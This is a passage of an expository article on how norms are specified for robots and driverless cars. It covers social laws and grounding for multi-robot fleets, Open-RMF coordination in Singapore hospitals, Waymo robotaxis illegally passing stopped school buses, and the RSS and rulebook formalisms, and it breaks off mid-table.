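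The robot that dodged the others could predict where they might move next because they obeyed the law, and it reached nearly five times as many goals as they did without colliding. The robot that ignored the others reached slightly more goals but collided about 16,000 times. Any programmer who knew these figures would be tempted to build a robot that dodges, but dodging works less well as more robots do it, because they become harder to predict. If every violation were detected, the penalty would have to reduce the number of goals a dodging robot reached by about four-fifths before obeying the law worked as well.

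Shoham and Tennenholtz's model has no penalty for breaking a law, because it leaves out unlawful actions. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, treat norms as soft constraints, which agents can break. Someone then has to monitor the agents and decide what happens after a breach. A social law becomes a norm in the full sense only when the designers provide for this monitoring and response, or when people start to object to robots that break it.

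The assumption that all robots have equal priority is the easiest to drop but may be the most awkward to replace. On the single loop, a robot carrying blood to an operating theatre can never overtake one carrying linen, and at the junctions of the second law it has to wait its turn. Designers could let urgent robots go first, but ordinary robots would then lose the original law's guarantee that a robot waits at most *k* times for each of the others. A steady stream of urgent deliveries could hold up the linen indefinitely. Two urgent robots that met would still need a rule to decide which goes first.

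### One norm for different machines

The model also assumes that all robots can perform the same actions, but a hospital may buy robots from several makers. To give way to a patient, a robot that can reverse might back into a doorway, while one that can only follow a fixed track has to stop before it enters the corridor. A norm that specified either movement would not work for the other robot.

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, handle this by separating an abstract norm from its meaning for particular machines. Their framework has three parts:

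- An institution consists of roles, actions, artifacts (the objects involved) and norms that connect them. In football, a goalkeeper must defend the goal.
- A domain describes an actual setting: the people and robots in it, the physical objects, and which agent can do what with which object.
- A grounding links the two. It assigns agents to roles, and matches actions to behaviours and artifacts to objects.

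Grounding an institution such as football means matching its roles and objects to particular agents and things. Children in a meadow do this when they agree that two trees are the goalposts and Tom is the goalkeeper. A robot tournament can use the same institution with a different grounding. Most norms apply a qualifier to a statement about roles, such as must(buyer, pay, seller), which means that the buyer must pay the seller. Other norms specify where or in what order something has to happen, or how many agents may fill a role.

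In the hospital, the norm could be must(carrier, give way, patient). The hospital would ground "carrier" in both robots, and would ground "give way" in reversing for one robot and stopping for the other. If it bought a third model, the hospital's engineers would have to supply a new grounding but could leave the norm unchanged. If the new robot had no behaviour that could count as giving way, they would find out before it reached the ward.

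Grounding introduces a new way for a robot to go wrong. If the engineers ground "patient" only in people lying on beds, a robot that follows the norm perfectly will drive past a patient in a wheelchair without yielding, even if its sensors register the chair. To a nurse, this grounding error would look like bad perception or a bad priority order.

Tomic and colleagues allow each agent only one role at a time. A delivery robot that suddenly has to carry blood could switch from carrier to emergency carrier, a role with different norms. The formalism makes this switch simple, but the staff still have to decide who may order it.

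### Robots from different makers in one building

When Changi General Hospital in Singapore began using robots in 2015, it had to build dedicated elevators that the robots could communicate with, according to *New software enables different robots to communicate with each other* (Wong, 2022). In 2018, the hospital, Singapore's National Robotics Programme and several partners launched the Robotics Middleware Framework, software that connects robots from different makers to each other and to a building's doors and elevators (*Singapore's National Robotics Programme reveals initiatives to advance robot adoption*, The Robot Report, 2025). The software is now open source under the name Open-RMF.

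Each maker usually supplies a program, the fleet manager, that directs its own robots. The *RMF Core Overview* of the Open Source Robotics Foundation (OSRF) explains how Open-RMF keeps several fleets apart:

1. A translating program called a fleet adapter connects each fleet manager to the system. The manager reports where it expects its robots to be and when.
2. A shared database, the traffic schedule, holds these itineraries. Fleet managers that can do so plan new routes around the ones already in it.
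3. The schedule looks ahead for conflicts that planning has not prevented, for example because an obstacle has delayed a robot.
4. When it finds one, it notifies the managers involved. Each proposes the itinerary it would prefer, and the others reply with itineraries that would fit around it.
5. A separate program, the "judge", selects one set of itineraries, and the managers direct their robots accordingly.

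OSRF's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a conflict as a case where the schedule has one robot's footprint entering another's vicinity. A robot's footprint is roughly the floor area it occupies, and its vicinity is the area other robots must keep out of. If the footprint has a radius of 0.4 metres and the vicinity a radius of 0.6 metres, two robots are in conflict whenever their centres are due to come within a metre of each other.

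Suppose a linen robot and a medicine robot from different makers are about to enter a narrow corridor from opposite ends. If the linen robot goes first, the medicine robot must wait 20 seconds, but if the medicine robot goes first, the linen robot must take a detour that adds 30 seconds to its trip. The standard judge treats all robots as equal and picks the smallest total delay, so the medicine robot waits.

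A fleet that cannot accommodate a proposal rejects it and sends back a set of routes its own robot could take, usually between 10 and 200. The other fleet then has to find a new proposal compatible with at least one of them. A planner that cannot find any solution can forfeit, which usually leaves another combination that works. If negotiations keep failing, the robots may end up standing still in front of each other. OSRF expects the next negotiation to succeed then, because stationary robots no longer upset each other's timing. That expectation is reasonable as long as the fleets can still change their routes, though it is not a measured result. Southey's robots could not change their routes because the law required them to wait.

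Fleets differ in how much control they give Open-RMF. Some let it choose their robots' paths, while others only let it pause and restart the robots, as a traffic light would. "Read-only" fleets report their positions but take no instructions, so other robots have to work around them. OSRF permits at most one such fleet in a shared space, because two that never yield would make deadlock almost unavoidable. Open-RMF can therefore handle one fleet that doesn't cooperate, as long as that fleet accurately reports where it is going.

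Even an honestly reported itinerary can become wrong. When a robot swerves around visitors, it departs from its itinerary, and other fleets plan around the wrong position until its adapter reports the change. A prospective user planning to deploy 50 or more robots raised this worry in the forum thread *Scalability of OpenRMF for large multi-robot deployments in dynamic environments (e.g., airports)*. The schedule itself can also fail. In *Traffic schedule node functionality and its fail over*, a developer explains that fleets can continue their tasks without it, but they lose the component that detects conflicts between them.

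Negotiation has turned out to take a lot of computing power, as Shoham and Tennenholtz predicted. One user reported in *High CPU Utilization During Negotiation Phase in Open-RMF* that whenever several robots negotiated, every core of the processor ran at 100%. The developers have been moving partway towards rules fixed in advance. *The State of Open-RMF* (2024), a set of slides from the robotics conference ROSCon, presents a feature that locks a cluster of lanes while one robot manoeuvres there, regardless of what the negotiation would have allowed. OSRF also outlines a plan to put a queue at each chokepoint, so that robots would negotiate only when moving from one queue to the next. These queues would serve much the same purpose as the junction rule on Shoham and Tennenholtz's grid.

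### Urgent deliveries

In Open-RMF, a fleet with an urgent task can force a negotiation by deliberately posting an itinerary that conflicts with the others, and whoever installs the system can program the judge to favour the urgent robot every time. A milder change would be enough in the corridor example. If the judge counted each second of delay to the medicine twice, the medicine's wait would count as 40 seconds and the linen robot's detour as 30, so the linen robot would take the detour.

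A hospital has to add such a ranking itself. In a document that dates partly from 2020, OSRF describes the standard judge as having no priorities or weights and explains how to replace it. Later versions of the software include some emergency functions. The change log on ROS Index lists 2023 fixes to a task that makes robots pull over in an emergency and to how the software assigns task priorities.

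Robots also compete for places to stop. When two need the same pickup point, a reservation system gives it to one and sends the other to a parking spot. In *How should the Destination Server support priorities between robots?*, the developer mxgrey points out that this system is first-come, first-served. If one robot is fetching linen and another medicine from the same closet, it might be right to delay the linen, and he asks how users should express that priority. A single priority number for each task would be simple, but the pharmacy and the laundry would have to agree on a scale, and each has reason to rate its own deliveries highly.

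### Use in hospitals and airports

By October 2025 the software was in use at Changi General Hospital and Changi Airport, according to The Robot Report. Singapore had also set up a national test site for it and issued two standards. One covers how robots exchange data with elevators and automatic doors, and the other covers how they communicate with central command systems.

The hospital version is called RoMi-H. Singapore's health ministry has recognised it as the platform for connecting automation in all public healthcare institutions, according to Changi General Hospital's *RoMi-H Empanelment Programme 2025* (2025), which names six companies certified to install it. According to the hospital's briefing slides for applicants (2025), companies that had never deployed Open-RMF had to show, among other things, that they could make it respond to emergencies to qualify.

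Despite official recognition, not every hospital has mixed fleets sharing its corridors. Sengkang General Hospital finished introducing 37 delivery robots in September 2025, all made by Mobile Industrial Robots. In the company's web page *Sengkang General Hospital (SKH)*, a hospital manager praises the robots' ability to connect to RoMi-H and describes central control of similar robots as a possibility. ROS-Industrial's *ROSCon 2025 & RIC-AP Summit 2025 Blog Series* gives better evidence of mixed fleets. It recounts visits in October 2025 to Changi General Hospital, where RoMi-H coordinated several fleets, to the airport, and to a hotel project that was still in progress. These accounts come mostly from organisations that promote or sell the technology, and none of them reports how often fleets negotiate or get stuck.

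In 2024 Open-RMF's developers considered it suitable for hospitals, hotels, malls and airports, but not yet for dense warehouses, for which they were planning a new version. Discussion of its traffic management continued on the Open Robotics forum in 2026. Commercial products now offer similar services. Tech.eu's *Munich's Olivaw raises b2venture-led seed round to unify robot fleets* (2026) reports that Olivaw's platform supports robots from more than 20 manufacturers and has paying customers in hospitals and airports.

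None of these systems can get planned routes from nurses or visitors. Panasonic's version of the software, which ROS-Industrial's group saw at a business district in Singapore, therefore checks whether people are in an elevator. It is also designed to stop robots from following a person by mistake.

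## Driverless taxis and stopped school buses

Vehicles on a public road have no shared schedule like Open-RMF's, so a driverless car has to predict what everyone else will do from lights, signs and movements. An American school bus gives unusually plain signals. When it stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends an arm with a stop sign, and other drivers must wait until it has finished. All 50 states have such a law, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

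Waymo, a self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was by then giving hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week in five cities. In two of them, Atlanta and Austin, its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. Some did so because their priorities were in the wrong order, and at least one because a person gave it false information.

### Reports from Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator aboard came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a school bus that was letting children off. It stopped, then turned right to get around the front of the bus, turned left across the front and drove away along the other side. It passed close to the children as it went by the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the bus, and then passed the extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator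 of vehicle safety, gave this account in its *ODI Resume* (2025) when it opened an inquiry on 17 October. The agency had learned of the incident from the media. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had likely happened before.

More cases soon followed in Austin, where every school bus has cameras that record drivers who pass illegally, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. In a letter to Waymo's lawyers on 20 November, the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD, 2025) counted 19 violations since the school year began, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Hafezizadeh, speaking for the district in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless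 Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not even stop first. A driver may leave a stop sign as soon as the way is clear, but must keep waiting for a stopped school bus even when the road is clear, because another child may be about to step out.

Waymo had written to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, but five of the 19 violations came after then. The district therefore demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. On 1 December, one of its cars passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to a district official in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The district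 said Waymo had now received its 20th citation of the school year. By then, Atlanta's schools knew of six cases.

EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* puts Waymo's Austin tickets at $300 each, so 20 of them would come to $6,000. On 24 November, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo by email whether it had stopped running at school hours, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. NHTSA (2025) followed with a formal letter on 3 December that made 12 numbered requests. Waymo had to describe the criteria by which a car or its remote staff could decide to pass a stopped bus, and to state how many stopped buses each car had encountered. For each incident, it had to supply video, a reconstruction of what the car had predicted other road users would do, and an explanation of the car's decision. Ignoring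 the letter could have cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day, more than four times the total for the 20 tickets.

Waymo announced a recall two days later, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported, and filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, none of which had to go back to a workshop, because Waymo owned them all and had already updated their software between 5 and 17 November. The recall mainly put the fault, its cause and its remedy on the public record.

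### Whether the cars should have kept running

In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updated cars performed better around school buses than human drivers do. If he was right, the district's demand might not have protected anyone, because people who could not get a Waymo at eight in the morning would have travelled in cars with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. Hafezizadeh said the district sees a little over 7,000 passes.

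Testing this argument requires knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers illegally pass a stopped bus, per stopped bus they meet. Waymo's Safety Board looked at figures for human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the company's recall report gives no rates for either. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reproduces a later statement by Peña that Waymo's cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country. One or two violations a week in Austin would be rare by comparison, but nobody outside the company could tell whether they were rarer than a human driver's. Waymo also pointed to its overall crash record, but that does not answer the complaint, because the district objected to cars passing buses whether or not they hit anyone.

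The safety researcher Philip Koopman asks how a company should decide whether to suspend service once it has documented proof that its cars are breaking traffic laws. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman adds that Waymo had options short of a full stop, such as putting safety drivers in the cars. That weakens the case for the refusal. In late November, Waymo knew of a specific fault, had just finished installing a fix and had little experience of how well it worked. Using safety drivers during school hours for a few weeks would have cost money, but no passengers would have had to switch to another car.

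### How a car could conclude that it was in the way

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in when they recall a vehicle. The company had designed its cars not to impede priority vehicles, among which it counted public buses and school buses. This is good manners on most streets. If a bus is trying to pull out and a car is blocking it, the car should move. But the cars also had to stay still for a school bus that was loading, and the two norms could clash as follows:

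1. The car met a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stopped or began to stop.
2. While it was yielding, its software estimated what the vehicles around it were trying to do, and concluded that the car might be impeding the bus or some other priority vehicle.
3. To get out of the way, the car drove on, past a bus that was still loading.

Both norms require a car to defer to the bus, so an engineer checking them separately would have found nothing wrong. They conflict only when a car that must stay stopped also classifies itself as blocking a vehicle.

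Waymo reported that its cars had avoided priority vehicles without this problem until a software release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others, and afterwards the software sometimes classified a car at a school bus as holding somebody up. The priority order had been wrong all along, but it had done no harm because the situation to which it applied had hardly ever come up. Road tests of the older software would probably have missed the error.

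This makes the fault partly one of perception. A bus that is letting children off is not trying to go anywhere, so a car that thinks it is blocking that bus has misread the situation. Waymo could have repaired the predictions, the priority order or both. The remedy it describes is a change to the order: a car no longer puts getting out of the way above staying put for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. That was the better choice. Any method of prediction will sometimes be wrong, and under the new order a wrong prediction of this kind does no harm at a school bus. The order also settles cases in which the prediction is right. If an ambulance really is stuck behind the car, it has to wait for the children. Not everybody would rank them that way. (Engineers have developed formal methods for writing such rankings down.)

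The recall report leaves some incidents unexplained. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine by late January. According to Blad, their count goes back to May 2025, three months before the August release, and any violations before the release must have had another cause.

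The five violations that the district cited against Waymo's letter of 5 November are weak evidence that the new software failed, because the update reached the cars gradually over the next 12 days and some of the cars involved may still have been running the old version. Waymo's assurance was premature, but the cars' behavior after 17 November, when the update was complete, is a better test of the software. Besides the 1 December incident, a car passed a bus on 19 December after slowing but not fully stopping, while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that bus cameras had by then recorded at least 22 passings in Austin, with children visible in seven.

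### A wrong answer from Michigan

We know much more about one of the later incidents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. The NTSB opened an investigation into the Austin incidents on 23 January 2026 and published preliminary findings about this one in March, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

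At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. It was a clear day, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each direction and no divider. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to the company's remote assistance staff, who advise its cars. Another vehicle went by on the Waymo's right. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo, and nobody was hurt.

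This happened during the hours when the district had asked Waymo not to run. If the company had agreed, this car would not have been there, though at least four of the other five vehicles would presumably still have passed the bus. A robot that learned its norms only by watching traffic on East Oltorf Street that morning would have learned that drivers do not wait for school buses. The norm of waiting still applied. Texas law makes it an offence not to stop and remain stopped, the district was demanding that drivers obey the law, and its cameras were recording those who did not.

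Until it received the answer, the Waymo had behaved better than anyone else on the street. It stopped and requested confirmation of something important instead of guessing, much as Railton recommends for a car that lacks information about the local custom. The human agent gave a false answer, but several other parts of the exchange could also have failed, so the fault may not lie only with the agent.

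The agent may have had a poor view. The NTSB's preliminary account does not describe what was on the agent's screen, and a dark, delayed or cropped camera image could hide a stop arm that was obvious from the pavement. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed, because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and "No" is correct if the answer to either is no. An agent who saw a yellow bus but no flashing lights would answer "No", and so would one who mistook it for some other bus. The car could not determine which of these the agent meant, or whether its own sensors contradicted the answer.

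Then there is the weight that the car gave to the answer. Suppose that the car's sensors put some probability on the bus having active signals, and that agents answer such questions wrongly at a fixed rate, independently of the car's own errors. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the signals are active in spite of a "No". If the car's estimate is *q* and the agent's error rate is *e*, that probability is

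*qe* / [*qe* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*)].

The figures below are made up to show how the two kinds of accuracy combine.

| Car's estimate before asking | After "No", if agents err 2% of the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 15.5% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 66.9% | 33.2% | 9.0% |

If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should go only when the probability that the bus is loading is below about 1%. If the car starts at 50%, it could rely on an agent that says the bus isn't loading and is wrong once in 200 answers. If it starts at 90%, the agent would have to be wrong less than about once in 900 answers, and at 99% the car should stay where it is whatever a single agent tells it. If the car and the agent use the same camera, glare could mislead both at once, so the agent's answer is worth even less.

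Nobody has published the Waymo's confidence level, but the calculation shows why a car should not simply replace its own observations with a remote answer. As at the intersection, going when the car should have waited is the worse mistake, because a wrong "No" sends the car past children, while a wrong "Yes" only keeps an empty taxi waiting. Waymo could therefore hold the car on a single "Yes" but release it on a "No" only if a second agent or the car's own sensors agreed.

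One argument against giving the car too much authority is that remote staff are there partly to correct its mistakes, such as stopping beside a parked bus with a broken stop arm. If the car could always overrule them, it might stay there all day. Asking a second person to check avoids that problem and adds a short delay.

Even if the agent was careless, Waymo is responsible for the exchange as a whole, because it chose the wording of the prompt, the image that the agent received and what the car would do with the reply. In December, NHTSA had asked what part remote assistance played and under what criteria it could send a car past a bus. A Senate investigation has since raised concerns about the industry's use of remote staff, according to School Bus Fleet.

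### Different remedies

A camera on a school bus would record much the same thing in either case, a car that slows or stops and then drives past the arm, and the district would send the same ticket. But the update Waymo installed in November could not have prevented the 12 January incident, because a rule that puts staying still for a loading school bus above everything else has no effect when the car has just accepted that no school bus is loading.

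| | The fault in the recall report | The incident of 12 January |
|---|---|---|
| What the car did correctly | Stopped or slowed for the bus | Stopped first and asked for confirmation |
| Why it drove on | To avoid impeding a priority vehicle | A remote agent answered "No" |
| Would a better priority order have prevented it? | Yes | No |
| Would better information have prevented it? | Often, if the car had known that it was blocking nobody | Yes |
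| Remedy | Rank staying put above getting out of the way | Clearer prompts and images, and a second check before a "No" releases the car |
| How to test the remedy | Stage encounters in which both norms apply | Show agents recorded buses and count their wrong answers |

Waymo could also have made the opposite mistake by responding to the autumn incidents with better cameras. The cars would have recognised flashing lights even more reliably and still driven off to make way for the bus. To choose the right remedy, investigators need to know what the car had concluded before it moved, and only the company's records can show them that, so NHTSA's demand for explanations mattered more than the tickets did. The tickets were enough to show that cars had broken the rule and that something had to change, but engineers could not tell from them what to change.

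The cars may also sometimes fail to recognise the signals, even without a conflict of norms or any influence from Michigan. Waymo told The Independent in January that it had been collecting data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions" around buses, which would be consistent with this explanation.

### The inquiry into the remedy

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query, which is a review of whether a recall has fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns, according to EcoloAuto. According to the filing, NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every affected car had the remedy.

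NHTSA's total is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, but the total must include many cases that the Austin district had not reported by January. The district had documented 23 by then, and it already knew of 19 of them on 20 November. Since most of NHTSA's incidents came after the remedy, the agency must have found others that happened later, in other places or without anyone issuing a ticket.

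Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Eight months without a citation would be an improvement on 1.5 violations a week, but schools are closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus without getting a ticket. According to Waymo's recall report, the first event that the company traced to the August software, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation, and Waymo found it by monitoring its cars. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* describes a report that a Waymo passed a stopped bus on 25 March 2026 while children were boarding.

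The remedy may have worked even if most incidents happened after it, because the period after it is much longer than the period before. If Waymo's cars had passed 20 stopped buses in the ten school weeks before the remedy and 25 in the 35 school weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen from 2 to about 0.7. A growing fleet would also meet more buses. To find out whether the cars improved, NHTSA needs the number of stopped buses they met in each period. In its December 2025 letter, sent barely two weeks after Waymo had finished installing the remedy, NHTSA asked only for each car's total to date.

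Even if the rate fell, the later incidents would still need an explanation. The query is meant to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to the filing quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. If cars were still moving off to avoid impeding a bus, the new priority order was incomplete or did not work as Waymo described. If most of the later cases resemble the one on East Oltorf Street, the new order may have worked as described, but the recall addressed only one of the reasons the cars were passing buses. Either finding could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall. The query was still open on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

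## Two formal rule systems for driverless cars

To remedy its school bus fault, Waymo ranked the norm of staying stopped for a loading bus above that of getting out of other vehicles' way. Engineers have built formal systems for stating such norms precisely. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) specifies how a car must drive so that it never causes a crash, and so determines who is to blame when one happens. Rulebooks rank norms and compare possible outcomes by how badly each outcome breaks them. A third method, which its inventors tested on a simulated vacuum cleaner, gives each norm a weight instead of a rank.

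### Blame without an ethical theory

RSS comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the fact that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car hemmed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbour swerves into it. They aim instead for a car that never causes a crash. The law of negligence already has a standard for this, the duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do things that could harm others. RSS turns one interpretation of that duty into mathematics, beginning with five common-sense rules:

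1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Under the third rule, a car that has priority must still try to avoid a crash. If it has a green light but another car has run a red light and is stuck in the middle of the junction, the first car must brake if it has room to. It must also brake for a pedestrian who steps out against a red light, but if he steps out too late for the car to stop, it is not responsible for hitting him. At the intersection discussed earlier, this rule would replace some of the crashes with delays.

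For each pair of cars, RSS defines safe distances lengthwise and sideways. A situation is dangerous when the cars are closer than the safe distance in both directions. Each car must then make a "proper response", such as braking at a certain rate after its reaction time, and a car that fails to do so is responsible for any crash that follows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that nobody crashes if every road user always responds properly. A crash can only happen after a situation has become dangerous, and the proper responses always bring the cars out of danger, or to a stop, before they touch.

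An investigator who applies these definitions needs positions, speeds and times, but does not have to compare harms or decide what makes an action wrong. RSS still involves value judgments. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligation and permission, interprets it as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. The line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts, so RSS takes its content from a community's norms, much as Railton proposes.

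RSS does not always assign blame for a crash. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, the leader swerves at the last moment around a stopped vehicle, and the follower hits the stopped vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the leader was also keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The leader broke the rules but was not in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility is unclear in this case.

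RSS also offers little guidance on the school buses, because its rules cover only collisions. A car that crept past the stop arm, always able to stop before reaching any child, could satisfy RSS and still break Texas law.

### The safe following distance

The first rule requires a car to stay far enough back that it can stop even if the car in front brakes hard. The minimum distance between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car is

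*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*,

or zero if this comes out negative. The example uses two cars travelling at 54 km/h.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Speed of the rear car | 15 m/s |
| *u* | Speed of the front car | 15 m/s |
| *ρ* | Response time, before the rear car starts to brake | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
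| *b* | Least braking that the rear car will then apply | 4 m/s² |
| *B* | Greatest braking to expect from the front car | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms, 7.5 and 0.4 metres, add up to the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, on the pessimistic assumption that it is speeding up. The third term, 34.0 metres, is its braking distance from its new speed of 16.5 m/s. The last term, which is subtracted, is the 14.1 metres the front car covers while it stops. The rear car must therefore stay about 27.8 metres behind.

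Now suppose that the front car is doing 13 m/s, but the rear car's sensors overestimate that speed by 2 m/s. The front car would stop in 10.6 metres instead of 14.1, so the rear car needs a gap of about 31.3 metres. If the gap is 29 metres, the rear car calculates that it has 1.2 metres to spare when it is actually 2.3 metres too close. It is breaking the rule but will not make the proper response, because it has not detected the breach.

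If the front car then brakes as hard as the formula allows, and the rear car does no more than the formula assumes, they collide at about 4.3 m/s. The rear car could still prevent this by braking at 4.3 m/s² instead of 4, which most cars can do on a dry road, so a breach of the safe distance is often harmless. *ScenePilot* (2026) generates difficult traffic scenes for testing driverless cars. It calls the RSS distances intentionally conservative and replaces them with shorter ones based on physical limits, so that it can find scenes that are dangerous under RSS but still survivable.

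The response time matters more than the speed error. Doubling the response time to one second raises the distance from 27.8 to 42.9 metres. This is awkward for driving services that run partly on computers outside the vehicle, because any network delay adds to the response time. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to these services.

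### When the sensors are wrong

RSS treats hidden objects differently from misread ones, and adjusts the norm for the hidden ones. A driver who hits a child behind a parked car may say he couldn't see her, and people reply that he should have been more careful. RSS therefore requires a car to allow for road users in every place it can't see, unless they would have to be moving unreasonably fast. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't dart into the road. That assumption is poor beside a school bus, but the limits can vary with place and situation, so a regulator could tighten them there.

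A car that misreads something in plain view gets no such allowance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim to make these errors extremely rare. They count four kinds: a car may miss an object, detect a "ghost" that isn't there, misjudge a position or speed, or misinterpret what it has detected, such as the colour of a traffic light. Like misses, ghosts can cause crashes, because a car that brakes hard for one can be hit from behind.

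They want at most one critical sensing error in a billion hours of driving, because people have a fatal crash about once in a million hours and they expect society to demand that machines do a thousand times better. Checking this directly would take over a billion hours of recordings. They propose instead to give the car three sensing systems, built separately on different technologies, and to let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. Suppose that each system misses a danger with probability *p* per hour and reports a false one with the same probability. Suppose also that any two make the same kind of error together at most *c* times as often as they would if their errors were unrelated. The chance of a critical error in an hour is then at most

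6*cp*².

With *p* at one in 100,000 and *c* equal to 1, this is 0.6 in a billion. Recordings on the order of 100,000 hours are enough to check each system by itself.

Whether the vote meets the target depends on *c*. If *c* is 100, the bound is 60 times the target, and if two systems always fail together, the vote achieves nothing. The paper gives fair reasons to expect *c* to be low. Radar works in bad weather but can misread metal objects, while cameras have the opposite weakness. In fog, a camera tends to miss objects, while lidar, which measures distance with lasers, tends to detect objects that aren't there. But testing each system separately cannot measure *c*. If *c* is 100, two systems would fail together about once in 100 million hours, so even 100,000 hours with both running would probably include no joint failures.

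Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect cars to keep more than the minimum distance for a comfortable ride, and the extra distance would absorb most small measurement errors. A gap of 32 metres would have covered the error in the example. *VLM-CASE* (2026) makes this margin explicit. It increases the RSS distance by an amount that grows with speed and as visibility worsens, and it assumes weaker braking on slippery roads. This helps in rain or fog, but the added amount disappears on a clear day, so it would not protect a car whose speed measurement was wrong for some other reason.

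No margin helps if the car fails to detect the vehicle ahead. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that RSS cannot guarantee even its first rule in that case, and argues for testing whether perception systems detect every object that matters to safety.

### Ranking the rules

RSS hardly needs a priority order, because its rules are designed not to contradict each other. Each nearby car limits how a car may accelerate, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies all of them. Its designers warn that a small addition could create a contradiction. If a car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front at the same time. The Waymo cars had much the same problem at school buses.

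Rulebooks are for norms that conflict with each other. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed them at nuTonomy, a driverless car company, and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rule is a function that assigns a number to each possible outcome. An outcome includes the movements of everyone involved. Zero means full compliance, and higher numbers mean worse violations. A rule that gave 1 for any speeding and 0 for none would give a car that had to exceed the limit no reason to exceed it by less. A better rule multiplies the time spent above the limit by the excess speed.

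A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order, which can be partial, so it may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* breaks less.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that comes up behind an obstacle and has four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked? | Leaves its lane? | Too close to the obstacle? |
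|---|---|---|---|
| A: stays behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes |
| B: squeezes past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| C: swings out over the line | No | Yes | No |
| D: swings out further | No | Yes | No |

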